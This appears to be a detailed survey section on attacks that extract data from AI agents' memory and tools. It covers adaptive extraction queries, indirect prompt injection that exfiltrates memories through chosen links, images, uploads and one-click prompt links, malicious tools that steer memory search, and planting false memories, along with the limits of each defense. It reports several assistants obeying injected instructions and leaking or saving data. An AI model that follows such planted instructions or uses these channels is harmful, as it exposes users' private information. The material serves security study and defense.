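MEXTRA's two-part structure comes from earlier attacks on document collections used in *retrieval-augmented generation*, where a model answers from documents that the software looks up for each question, much as an agent looks up its memories. According to *InjecMEM* (2026), a paper about planting false memories, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had already paired a cue that steers retrieval with a command to repeat the results. Di Maio and colleagues (2024) then used each answer to choose the next query, so that the attack gradually worked through the hidden collection. Their attack ran on an ordinary home computer with an open model. Organizing a collection as a graph of linked facts doesn't prevent such attacks. In *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found these systems highly vulnerable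 even under strict query limits.

Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ADAM*, brought this adaptive approach to agent memory in April 2026. Their attack estimates how the data in the store is distributed and uses entropy to choose its queries. Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>*, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

In the clinic's log, suppose the attacker is 95% sure, judging by the answers so far, that a question about blood pressure would bring up cardiology records, with a 5% chance of something else. The entropy is 0.29 bits, so she would learn little by asking it. A question about referrals might bring up any of four departments with equal probability, so its entropy is 2 bits. She asks about referrals, updates her estimate with whatever comes back, and chooses again. MEXTRA's prompts, by contrast, keep bringing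 up cardiology records if their wording happens to favor them.

Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists the scores on two pages, *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on EhrAgent (test)* and *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on ReAct (test)*. ReAct is a general design for agents that alternate between reasoning and acting, and Pirate is Di Maio and colleagues' method.

| Model | EHRAgent: ADAM | EHRAgent: MEXTRA | EHRAgent: Pirate | ReAct: ADAM | ReAct: MEXTRA | ReAct: Pirate |
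|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 80 | 55 | 58 | 81 | 39 | 48 |
| Qwen2-72B | 82 | 54 | 54 | 75 | 40 | 50 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 76 | 46 | 43 | 73 | 38 | 46 |
| Mistral-7B | 79 | 45 | 38 | 70 | 36 | 51 |

On its EHRAgent page, Wizwand labels these scores "equality" and adds a second column called "extraction error", in which ADAM has the highest values. The "extraction error" label is probably wrong. The second column is almost exactly the first divided by 90, which is what we would expect if the first counted unique records and the second gave the extraction efficiency of, say, 30 queries with *k* = 3. On this reading, ADAM's efficiency on EHRAgent with ChatGPT-4 was 0.89 and MEXTRA's was 0.61. MEXTRA's score is well above the 0.42 that Wang and colleagues measured on the same kind of agent, so the set-ups must have differed, and the scores are useful only for comparing attacks with each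 other.

ADAM beats the next-best attack by 19 to 34 points in all eight comparisons. Feedback alone doesn't guarantee a lead, since Pirate does worse than MEXTRA with the two smallest models on EHRAgent. *ADAM* also reports success rates of up to 100% in its abstract. A success rate measures the share of attempts that succeed, not the share of the store that the attacker extracts.

#### Questions that look ordinary

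An attacker who learns from earlier answers may not need to ask for records. In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted the documents and databases behind an agent's tools using questions that look normal. Their attack, ToolSiphon, takes names, identifiers and other details from one answer and uses them in the next question. For example, if the answer to a question about pelvic pain mentions a particular diagnosis, the next question asks about similar cases with that diagnosis.

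The agent had ten tools, so the attacker also had to word her questions to make it choose the right one. With 200 questions and 200 records behind each targeted tool, ToolSiphon recovered 74.3% of the records on average when the attacker had rough descriptions of the other tools, and 66.3% when she didn't. The best of the older attacks that Zang and colleagues adapted recovered 47.0% and 42.2%, respectively. Following up on earlier answers contributed the most. On three of the six datasets, a version that only followed up recovered 56.7% of the records, while a version that only aimed at the right tool recovered 29.0%.

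These were reference collections rather than memories, but some agents also search their memories through a tool. In a clinic's log, one colleague's question can easily contain a patient's name, and searching for that name can turn up the next question.

### Whether newer models still repeat the records

GPT-4o is an old model, and its successors have had more training in refusing such requests. In *SPORE*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested models from early 2026 with prompts in the style of MEXTRA and with their own single-query attack. (An attack from July 2026 that relies on a malicious tool is also called SPORE.) They used 560 test cases containing private data such as bank account numbers, addresses and phone passwords. They put this data directly into the model's context, where records from a shared store end up after retrieval, so the experiment tests whether a model will reveal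 what it has received but not whether the right record would be retrieved.

In SPORE, the attacker asks the model for a slightly altered copy of the private item and describes the item as something harmless. Suppose a door code is 4711 and the model adds 2 to one digit, returning 4731. The attacker doesn't know which digit changed, but subtracting 2 from each digit in turn leaves only three possible codes: 2731, 4531 and 4711. Cui and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the true value was among at most 20 candidates. The attacker needed 5.45 guesses on average, few enough to avoid being locked out by many services that limit failed attempts, though not by the strictest.

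| Model | MEXTRA, first attempt | MEXTRA, within five | SPORE, first attempt | SPORE, within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 54% | 69% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1% | 5% | 61% | 90% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 3% | 12% | 35% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.4% | 1% | 22% | 49% |

Claude Opus 4.6 refused or ignored the open request every time, but disclosed the same kind of information in most cases when the request was presented as a formatting task. Despite its low MEXTRA figure, GPT-5.4-mini was also vulnerable to a different attack, which shows the model 20 examples of the desired behavior and succeeded 63% of the time on the first attempt.

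Some services also return the most likely alternatives for each word fragment, with their probabilities. Cui and colleagues used these to recover the item without guessing. This raised first-attempt success on GPT-5.4 from 69% to 73%, but on GPT-5.4-mini success fell to 45%, from 61% with guessing.

A shared log may still be unsafe with Claude Opus 4.6, despite MEXTRA's 0% result on that model. Developers train models to protect account numbers and passwords, but a colleague's question about missed appointments looks like ordinary office work, so a model may be less likely to withhold it.

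### What user isolation prevents

The main objection, which is correct for this attack, is that nobody should be able to retrieve other people's records. If the software searches only the receptionist's own records, *M<sub>u</sub>*, the prompt contains only what she typed herself, and no wording can make the model repeat text it never received. Zang and colleagues tested ToolSiphon on tools with permission levels and found that it recovered nothing above the attacker's level, though it worked as well as before within that level. MEXTRA and ADAM can't extract strangers' records from a consumer assistant that keeps each user's memories separate and filters every search path.

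The objection does not hold for stores that are meant to be shared, such as EHRAgent's log. Team assistants are a mixed case, because everyone on a project may need its deadlines and decisions but not what one member told the assistant about her sick leave. Isolating teams from each other prevents outsiders from retrieving that information, but not her teammates.

Shared examples are also hard to protect because the operator wants the agent to use a colleague's question without showing it to the user. An access rule can control whether the question enters the prompt. Once it is there, it stays hidden only if the model doesn't reveal it, and the results above suggest that a determined user can get the model to do so.

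The clinic would do better to save examples without names. The agent could save the question as "Which of this doctor's patients missed an appointment in this month?" and replace the names in the database query with placeholders. It would still learn how to write the query. The names have to be removed from both the question and the query before the example enters the shared log, because a query that still contained them would leak just as much.

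Zang and colleagues examined 4,626 tools from three ecosystems and found that 56.2% had no tool-level permissions. Among 735 official plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents, the figure was 76.2%. Many such tools may serve public information that needs no protection, and the survey didn't cover memory stores, so these percentages aren't an estimate of how many agents leak memories. But they make it unwise to assume that someone has set up access rules.

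Isolation also stops only attackers who use their own sessions. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack in which the victim's agent retrieves the victim's records, as it is allowed to, and passes them to a malicious tool.

### Filters and query limits

Operators who must share records can try to detect extraction as it happens. Filtering users' requests works best against blunt ones. When Cui and colleagues had a safety model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, rate the risk of attack prompts, it gave MEXTRA an average of 94% and SPORE 11%. The model rated both attacks in the same batch, so SPORE may have seemed less risky beside the blunter MEXTRA than it would have alone. Still, in one case the detector treated the private item as an expired public number, as the attacker had claimed.

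Ordinary-looking questions are harder still to filter. When Zang and colleagues blocked words such as "copy" and "repeat", ToolSiphon's recovery of health records fell only from 82% to 77%. A detector running on GPT-5.1 did better but still let a good deal through, because no single question reveals the intention behind the series. The most effective general defense was an instruction in the agent's system prompt to reject extraction attempts, which reduced recovery from 82% to 58% for health records, from 59% to 42% for marketing e-mails and from 74% to 63% for legal texts. The attack also worked on private test agents that the researchers built with OpenAI's GPTs, Coze and Dify, even though all of these agents had such an instruction.

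Cui and colleagues tested a defense called IGNORE, which uses a prompt injection technique against the attacker. It cut SPORE's first-attempt success rate from 35% to 3% on Qwen3.6-Plus, but only from 69% to 66% on GPT-5.4, the stronger model.

An output filter compares the agent's answer with the stored records and blocks any answer that repeats too much of a record. It is well suited to stopping MEXTRA, which asks for past questions word for word, provided it also checks the results of code and the text that an agent types into search boxes. It is weaker against paraphrase. When Zang and colleagues filtered answers by their overlap with the source text, ToolSiphon recovered less but still worked, partly because an answer may reword a record and include only some of its facts. SPORE's altered copies would also escape a filter that looks for the exact stored number. A filter could look for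 near matches instead, but it would block more legitimate answers.

Query limits cap the number of records an attacker can extract, since *n* queries can return at most *n* × *k* records. Ten queries a day with *k* = 4 would allow at most 40 records a day. The best of the older attacks in Zang and colleagues' comparison found few new records after 50 to 70 queries, so a limit above that would hardly have affected it. ToolSiphon was still finding new records at 200 queries, so a limit below 200 would help against it. Its recovery held steady when the collection grew from 200 to 500 records, then declined at 700 and 1,000 because 200 queries were too few to cover the larger collections.

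A limit on the number of queries, however, would treat attackers and honest users who ask many questions alike. Zang and colleagues sent the same health tool 200 questions from MedQA, a set of expert-level medical questions. The answers touched on 41% of the records, against 82% for ToolSiphon, and reproduced far less of the text. Counting how many different records each user has received, and how much of each, would better distinguish the two kinds of user. Zang and colleagues also call for defenses that consider what a user has accumulated over many interactions.

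Neither kind of count protects a particular record. A receptionist who wants to know what a colleague asked about one patient can name the patient in her first request and stop there. If she only wants to know whether the colleague asked about that patient, the agent may not have to repeat the question.

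## Web pages and documents that make an assistant send out its memories

With indirect prompt injection, an outsider doesn't question a memory store himself but gets the victim's own assistant to do it for him.

Suppose the user with the cardiology appointment asks her assistant for the opening hours of a café where she could meet the auditors. The café's page contains instructions telling the assistant to report what it knows about its user. User isolation wouldn't prevent a leak, because the assistant searches only her own records.

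### Three conditions for a leak

This theft is possible when an assistant has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and has a way of sending data out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and applies it to Claude in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026).

An outsider can steal data this way only if the assistant has memories or other private data, reads hostile text, and has a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. The outsider gives the assistant orders through the hostile text. Without a way to send data out, the assistant may still obey them, but the result stays in the user's own conversation.

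Browsing meets two of the three conditions. To read a page, the assistant must request it from a server, and whoever runs that server can see the address requested. An assistant with memory and a browsing tool therefore meets all three without any unusual settings.

### The Memory Heist

Paul exploited this in Claude in July 2026. Claude's `web_fetch` tool was meant only for reading. It sends GET requests, the kind a browser sends to load a page, so stolen data can only go in the address. If Claude could open any address, an attacker could ask it to visit one ending in "cardiology-12-may" and read the appointment in the server's log.

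Anthropic had anticipated this and restricted the tool to addresses that appeared in the user's message, in web search results, or as links on a page that Claude had already fetched. When Paul asked Claude to add his name to the address of his test site, the request failed.

The rule about links left a gap, because the owner of a site decides what it links to. Paul built a start page with 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. Each led to a page with 27 more links, whose addresses were one character longer, and his server generated these pages as Claude requested them. To spell "ayush-paul", Claude opened /a, then /ay, then /ayu, and so on. Each choice of link revealed one more character, and after ten requests the whole name was in the server's log, even though Claude had not composed any of the addresses.

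A choice among *N* equally likely links carries log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, so ten choices among 27 carry

$$10 \times \log_2 27 \approx 10 \times 4.75 = 47.5 \text{ bits}$$

Ten requests are enough to single out one of about 200 trillion strings. The word "cardiology" has ten letters, so it would take ten requests after the one that loads the start page. *The Read-Only Lie*, from the blog אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם, estimates that Paul's full demonstration spelled out some 30 characters, or about 143 bits.

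This channel is very slow, but an attacker who knows what he is looking for needs few requests. If his page lists 1,000 employers, each with its own link, he could learn where the user works from a single click by the assistant (about 10 bits). A page with two links is enough to find out whether she has a heart condition. Limiting the number of requests would therefore mainly hinder an attacker who wants free text.

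Getting Claude to follow the links was harder than building them. Simple injections were unreliable, and Claude treated a story about a loyalty scheme as suspicious. Paul succeeded with a café website whose entry page posed as a security check by Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites from automated traffic. The page gave a routine-sounding reason why an assistant had to identify its user. Paul's server showed the page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the link would not have seen it.

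Claude gave away Paul's name, employer and hometown. Paul had never told Claude his hometown. According to *The Read-Only Lie*, Claude inferred it from the name of a high school hackathon. A filter that looked for stored addresses would have missed the hometown.

Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links it finds on fetched pages. Willison reports that Anthropic paid Paul no bounty because it said it had already identified the problem internally. Anthropic's public developer documentation, quoted in Willison's earlier post *Claude API* (2025), had allowed addresses from previous fetch results and acknowledged a "residual risk". Willison tested the consumer app at the time and concluded that nobody could use the tool to extract data, since it refused addresses that Claude had constructed. He understandably overlooked that Claude could still send data by choosing which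 addresses to fetch from a list.

Tencent's Zhuque Lab reproduced the attack on its own agent in *Why AI Agent's Memory Becomes Attacker's Data Goldmine*. The lab used 37 links per page, adding links for the digits, and extracted an API key (a password for software) at one to two seconds per character, so a 40-character key would take about a minute. The lab had told its agent to follow any instructions it found on web pages, so the test confirms that the channel works but provides little evidence about whether a commercial assistant would obey the page.

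### Other entrances and exits

#### Images and lists of links

An older method works without a browsing tool. The injected instructions make the assistant include an image in its answer, with the stolen data in the image's address. When the app displays the answer, it loads the image, which sends the data to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes such a leak in the Grok assistant. It exposed users' chat messages and worked on the first try for three volunteers. xAI closed the report, saying the flaw had no practical impact.

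OpenAI tried to stop ChatGPT from leaking data through images with a check called `url_safe`, which removes suspicious links from answers before the user sees them. *HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, describes a way around it. The check always accepted addresses at bing.com, and Bing gives every page in its index a tracking link at that domain that redirects to the page. The researchers couldn't add data to these fixed links, so they had Bing index one page for each letter. ChatGPT then spelled out private information as a series of images.

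They also had to get past a second barrier. ChatGPT left the reading of web pages to another model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. An instruction in a blog comment could take over SearchGPT, but couldn't make it leak them. However, SearchGPT's summaries were passed to ChatGPT, which did have access to the memories. The researchers therefore had SearchGPT end its summary of the blog with further instructions. When the user sent her next message, ChatGPT treated these as part of the conversation and followed them.

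Radware's *ZombieAgent* used the same spelling trick to get around a different rule. By September 2025, ChatGPT opened addresses only exactly as it had received them. The attack began with an e-mail containing a ready-made address for every letter and digit. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something with her Gmail, it read the e-mail and opened the addresses that spelled out the data. These requests came from OpenAI's servers, so nothing on the user's computer could have blocked them.

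Paul's growing addresses keep the characters in order automatically, but a flat list does not, so Radware supplied a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. With 36 possible characters, ten positions need 360 addresses. That is a lot of links for an e-mail, but the sender can hide them from a human reader, for example by using white text on a white background.

#### A trusted address that accepts uploads

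The attack that Oasis Security named Claudy Day used a much faster channel. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) explains how a link to claude.ai could open a new chat with a question already typed in. The link could also contain instructions that the text box didn't show but Claude received when the user pressed Enter. A flaw in how claude.com redirected visitors let an attacker place the link behind a Google ad that displayed Anthropic's web address.

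The technical report *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) explains why the browsing tool didn't work for this attack: it wasn't available for the first message of a chat, and Claude declined to open suspicious addresses. But Claude could also run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can contact only a few approved servers, including Anthropic's API, which developers use to access its models and store files. The hidden instructions supplied the attacker's API key. Claude searched the chat history, wrote what it found to a file and used the key to upload the file to the attacker's account.

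Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had shown this channel in October 2025. *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* (Underhill, 2025) reports that he could send up to 30 megabytes per upload. Claude would need about 50 million requests to send that much by following links, at 4.75 bits per link. Anthropic first treated his report as a model behavior issue outside its vulnerability program, then accepted it as a security issue on 30 October.

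Later attacks used the same channel. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reports that the security firm PromptArmor used it against Cowork in January, and Claudy Day followed in March. In July, Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* described a link that opened Claude's desktop app and sent the attacker's prompt without waiting for the user to press Enter. Anthropic has fixed the automatic sending and the misleading ads, but Oasis Security reports no fix for the upload channel. Underhill suggests an obvious fix that would inconvenience few users, which is to let the sandbox use the API only with the user's own account.

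#### One click in Copilot

Attackers could also exploit Microsoft's Copilot with links that fill in a prompt. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack that needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link to run a prompt in the victim's logged-in session. Copilot's safeguard removed sensitive data from a web request only on the first attempt, so the same request succeeded when Copilot repeated it. The attacker's server could then answer each request with a new question. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history. The attack continued after the user closed the chat.

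Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) again combined a link that ran its prompt when the page loaded with Copilot's ability to fetch web pages. The prompt could ask for stored memories, recent chats and e-mail. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft took eight months to release the fix. A third Varonis attack, SearchLeak, targeted the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and took e-mails, calendar data and files rather than memories, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

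These link attacks deliver instructions as if the user had typed them, so strictly speaking they are not indirect injections. This also makes them harder for a model to resist, because developers can train it not to follow instructions in a web page, but it is supposed to do what its user asks.

#### Cases since August 2026

Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak*, published on 20 August 2026, describes an attack that only requires the user to ask Grok to summarize a web page. The page contains encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. A filter that scans the page's text doesn't detect the instructions because it doesn't decrypt them. Grok decrypts them in its code sandbox, then treats the decrypted text as trustworthy output from its own program.

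Adversa AI told xAI about the problem in June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. Adversa's description mentions full chat histories, but Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data Using Encrypted Prompt Injection* lists only the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the active conversation. According to that article, the attack did not reach long-term memory, though the same channel could leak any memories included in the prompt.

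In November, researchers bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a setting that adds restrictions against such leaks. They used a flaw in the preview of HTML, the code of web pages, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the flaw exposed the entire chat history. OpenAI has patched it. Later that month, Antipov (2026), in *ИИ больше нельзя верить* ("AI can no longer be trusted"), reported that a web page had made Meta's agent Muse send chats to an outside server and rewrite its memories.

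| Attack | What the victim does | How the data leaves | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackedGPT (ChatGPT) | Asks about a blog or a topic | Images in the answer | Partly fixed by November 2025 |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | Asks for help with e-mail | Choice of supplied addresses | Fixed on 16 December 2025 |
| Reprompt (Copilot) | Clicks a link | Data in a web address | Fixed in January 2026 |
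| Claudy Day (Claude) | Clicks a link, presses Enter | Upload to the attacker's account | Hidden prompt and redirect fixed; no reported fix for uploads |
| Memory Heist (Claude) | Asks about a web page | Choice of links | Fixed by mid-July 2026 |
| CoSnitch (Copilot) | Clicks a link | Data in a web address | Fixed on 18 August 2026 |
| Encrypted instructions (Grok) | Asks for a summary of a page | Tool with internet access | Still open on 20 August 2026 |
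| Lockdown Mode bypass (ChatGPT) | Nothing beyond normal use | HTML preview | Fixed by November 2026 |

All of these attacks are demonstrations by researchers. None of the disclosures names a real victim, and Varonis says it has seen no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch. This is only weak evidence that nobody has used such attacks, because they are hard to notice. Copilot fetching an address that contains a password looks like any other page request on a company's network monitor. The assistant's operator is better placed to detect the attacks. *The Read-Only Lie* suggests searching for rapid requests to one site in which each address is one character longer than the last, though documentation spread over numbered pages can cause false alarms.

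### What each defense costs

#### Training the model to resist

A model that ignores instructions in web pages barely inconveniences the user, apart from occasionally refusing a legitimate page, and it stops crude attempts, as Paul found. But an attacker can keep rewriting his story until one version works, then show it to many assistants. If the attack failed 99% of the time, a page read by 10,000 assistants would still succeed against 100 of them.

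The measured rates are well below 99%. *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* ("One e-mail, and the AI assistant is already lying to you"; Antipov, 2026) reports an e-mail attack in which even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved false data to its memory in 49% of cases. That test measured what the model saved, not what it sent out, but both depend on whether it follows a stranger's instructions. There has been some progress, as Adversa AI's success rate against Google's Gemini fell sharply over the summer of 2026, but the company was testing whether encrypted requests could produce forbidden content, not whether a page could steal data.

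#### Limiting which addresses the assistant can open

Ordinary software enforces rules about addresses, so they work even when an attacker has completely fooled the model, but some block more than others. Banning the assistant from composing addresses stops the simplest attacks and has few drawbacks, but Paul and Radware both got around such a ban by supplying ready-made addresses.

Anthropic's ban on following links from fetched pages also stops Paul's method. However, Claude can no longer go from a café's home page to its menu unless the user pastes the menu's address or a search finds it. Search results may not be entirely safe either, since Tenable easily got one page per letter into Bing's index.

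OpenAI set a different limit after Radware's report. ChatGPT no longer opens links from e-mails unless they are publicly well known, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. This rule would block an address that exists only to signal the letter "c", but it would also block the private link in a clinic's confirmation e-mail, which the user might well want her assistant to open.

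Anthropic offers developers a stricter option that limits the tool to a list of approved domains. This suits an agent that needs only a company's own documentation, but it is useless for general browsing. Developers also have to make sure that nobody can use a listed domain to pass data to a third party, as was possible with Bing and Anthropic's API, even though both looked safe.

Willison pointed out a further problem for developers in 2025. The fetch tool accepts any address in the user's message, but many applications paste e-mails or documents into that message before sending it to the model. The tool then treats an attacker's address in a pasted e-mail as one the user supplied.

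#### Asking the user

Luz recommends requiring the user's approval before an assistant uses tools in response to the first prompt of a chat. This would have interrupted Claudy Day just as Claude was about to upload a file the user had never mentioned. Approval works well for actions like this, which are rare and have consequences the user can understand.

Asking the user for approval works badly for page loads. In an attack like Paul's, she would have to approve a visit to a café's website, then to a page called "c", then to one called "ca". None of these requests shows her that the assistant is sending out the word "cardiology", and someone who has to approve ten of them will probably stop reading them. *The Read-Only Lie* proposes a less demanding version, in which the assistant may follow links only on sites that the user has named in the conversation. That would protect her from hostile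 sites that the assistant finds on its own, but not from the café's site if somebody sends her the link and she pastes it into the chat, because pasting the link counts as naming the site.

An attacker can also wait for an approval the user expects to give. In *PromptFiction*, the injected instructions did nothing until the user asked Claude to write a program. The user then approved saving the file without knowing that Claude had added the attacker's code to it. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison describes attacks that change an agent's settings so that dangerous tools no longer require approval.

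#### Keeping memories away from untrusted text

The most reliable defense is to keep memories out of any session that reads strangers' text. OpenAI has tried this in two ways, and researchers found a gap in each. SearchGPT had no memories, but its text went back to a model that did. OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat that had already used connected apps such as Gmail, but Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and the e-mail afterward.

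A sound rule would have to stop an assistant from loading memories in a session where it has already read untrusted text. It would also have to stop the assistant from reading untrusted text after loading memories, unless every exfiltration channel is closed. If a memory summary goes into every conversation, the second restriction applies from the first message, so the user would have to start a separate chat without memory whenever she wanted to browse.

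This deprives her of much of the benefit of a personal assistant. To find a café that is open when she and the auditors are free, the assistant needs both her diary and the café's website. A designer could still allow this task by having a model without memories visit the website and return only the opening hours, as times in a fixed format. Software would discard anything else, so an attacker could not use the reply to pass on instructions. A second model with no internet access could then compare the hours with the diary. This would not work for summarizing an article, because a summary is free text and can carry instructions from one model to the other.

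## Malicious tools and instructions that stay in memory

The café's web page can steal the user's records only while her assistant is reading it. A leak can last much longer if the hostile text comes from a tool that the assistant keeps calling, or if the assistant saves a hostile instruction in its memory. A malicious tool alone meets two of the three conditions for theft, because an attacker writes its replies and every call to it sends data out.

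### A tool that searches its user's memories

Suppose the user asks whether she should cycle to her appointment. Her assistant calls a weather tool and gives it a city and a date. These values are the call's *parameters*, and the tool's developer can see them. The attack in *Isolated but Exposed*, SPORE, uses such calls to empty a memory store. (Cui and colleagues' attack of the same name is unrelated.)

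SPORE relies on agents that, at every step of a task, retrieve the *k* memory records nearest to the latest input and then decide what to do next. After a tool call, the latest input is the tool's reply, so whoever writes the reply also writes the next search query. A reply about hearts brings the cardiology appointment into the prompt. If an earlier reply contained an instruction to include retrieved records in the next call, the agent sends the appointment to the tool as a parameter, and the tool returns another query. As with the café's page, isolating users from each other doesn't prevent the leak.

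The attacker needs to publish a tool that people add to their agents. The tool can be harmless at first, since he can change its replies on his own server later. He cannot see the model, the prompt or the memory store, but he can open an account with the same agent, fill it with invented memories and practice the attack there.

#### Why the command and the search cue have to be separate

The obvious design puts a command and a search cue in every reply. As with MEXTRA's prompts, the repeated command would then keep bringing up the same records. Suppose a cue about health has the embedding (1, 0, 0), a cue about money (0, 1, 0) and the command (0, 0, 1). On their own, the two cues have a cosine of 0 and retrieve different records. As a simplification, let the embedding of a joined text point in the direction of the sum of its parts, with the command counting double because it is longer. The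 cosine is then

$$\frac{(1,0,2)\cdot(0,1,2)}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{5}} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

The researchers tried to find commands that would control the agent without moving the embedding, but whatever improved one made the other worse.

SPORE sends the command and the cue in separate tool replies. The first reply contains only the command, which the agent keeps in its *short-term memory*, the running record of the current conversation. Later replies contain only a cue. The search therefore uses the cue alone, while the command remains in the model's input.

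The attacker can now steer the search. His tool computes embeddings for the records it has received and groups them into clusters. To explore around a cluster, it sends back a record from the edge as the next cue. To find new territory, it picks the keyword *a* that lies farthest from its nearest cluster center *c*, which means the highest value of

$$S(a) = \min_{c}\,\big(1 - \cos(E(a), c)\big)$$

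The attack switches methods after four rounds without a new record. Either method alone stalled at roughly 80 to 100 of the 200 stored records. The attacker's encoder doesn't have to match the agent's, since three different encoders gave nearly the same results.

#### How tool-call limits bind

Agent frameworks commonly stop an agent after 5 to 20 tool calls per user request. If the agent reaches the limit, the user sees an error, so SPORE has to end each cycle before then. In a cycle of *N* replies, the first is the command and the last tells the agent to answer the user normally. That leaves *N* − 2 cues, which can retrieve at most (*N* − 2) × *k* records. With *N* = 5 and *k* = 3, a cycle retrieves at most 9 records, so covering 200 records would take at least 23 cycles. Each cycle needs a new user request, and the owner of a weather tool, for example, can't control how often users ask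 about the weather.

The last reply therefore also plants an instruction to start again. If it stays in short-term memory, the user's next question in the same conversation can set off another cycle, whatever it is about. If the agent writes it to long-term memory, a question in a later session can retrieve it. The researchers tested these versions on GPT-5-mini with 200 records of medical conversations:

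| Where the restart instruction stays | What the user does | Records extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Triggers the tool 200 times | 80.0% |
| Short-term memory | Triggers it 20 times and keeps chatting after each | 47.0% |
| Short-term memory | Triggers it once and keeps chatting | 14.0% |
| Long-term memory | Triggers it once, then asks 200 routine questions in new sessions | 76.5% |

The first case, which the paper calls "unlimited", amounts to one trigger per record. The 47% counts only the 20 triggers, not the ordinary questions that restarted the attack in between. The last row is the most worrying, since a single use of the tool did nearly as much damage as 200 uses. However, the routine questions resembled the text in which the attacker had hidden the instruction, and the share fell to 42% with less similar questions.

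Separating the command from the cue makes a clear difference. In the 200-trigger test, the best older attack extracted 30% after being adapted to work through a tool, and MEXTRA extracted 3%.

These results depend on the agent searching its memory automatically with each tool reply. The researchers list ChatGPT among systems that retrieve automatically, but they ran the attack on their own agents and on private ones built with Dify and Coze, where it extracted between 29.5% and 67.5%. If a model decides for itself when and what to search, as Claude does with past chats, the tool has less direct control over the search. Users may also notice that something is wrong, since only 61.5% of their questions got a proper answer in the 200-trigger test, and people tend to remove a weather tool that fails that often.

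If a malicious tool requires users to log in through the OAuth standard, the access token may identify each user, which would let the attacker match stolen records to individual victims.

### Instructions that the assistant saves

A web page, document or e-mail can also leave a lasting instruction in an assistant's memory, without a malicious tool. The attack has four stages: exposure, writing, recall and disclosure. Suppose the assistant reads the café's page in May and saves a note that its user keeps copies of her schedules on a server, which the attacker controls. In July she asks the assistant to export her calendar. The search retrieves the note, and the assistant uploads a copy of the calendar to that server.

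Once the assistant has read the page, the chance of a leak is the product of the remaining stages:

$$P(\text{leak}) = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{recall} \mid \text{write}) \times P(\text{disclosure} \mid \text{recall})$$

Rehberger demonstrated the full attack on ChatGPT in September 2024, a few months after OpenAI added saved memories. A web page made the macOS app save an instruction to memory, and from then on the app sent the user's messages and its own answers to his server in image URLs. OpenAI stopped the app from leaking data through images, but hostile pages could still write memories.

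#### Writing

Rehberger's newer test shows how much harder writing to memory has become. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes an image, made by ChatGPT, with a puzzle whose solution is a false fact about the user. In April 2026, Rehberger gave the image to Claude Opus 4.7 and asked only for an analysis. Claude detected something suspicious in all ten runs but still saved invented facts in five of them, for example that he was a NASA astronaut.

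No data left Claude in this test. The guidance for its memory tool prohibited saving verbatim commands, and Rehberger found instructions harder to plant than facts. But a fact can have the same effect as a command, as the note about copies of schedules does. Anthropic closed his report as a safety issue and referred him to another address, but he got no reply there. Anthropic has since replaced this memory design for most users, so the rate of 5 in 10 may no longer hold.

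In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of how often models save false memories. They optimized one reusable attack template and combined it with 700 pairs of documents and false memories, 200 of which were meant to change what an agent does. When the model controlled its own memory tool, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of those 200, Gemini 3.1 Pro 67% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 6.5%. Sonnet often told the user that it had found an instruction in the document and wouldn't follow it.

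Many services have a separate model, the *memory manager*, write the memories. In this experiment the manager saw the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document. It still saved the attacker's claim in 46.5% of cases with GPT-5.5, because the assistant had repeated the claim in its answer. On the same conversations, pooled over six assistants, Claude Haiku 4.5 as memory manager saved the false memory in 24% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 64%.

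These figures come from simulations of each product. Pulipaka and colleagues also replayed 25 attacks on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. Because they chose attacks that had already succeeded, this result confirms that the simulations were realistic but isn't an overall success rate.

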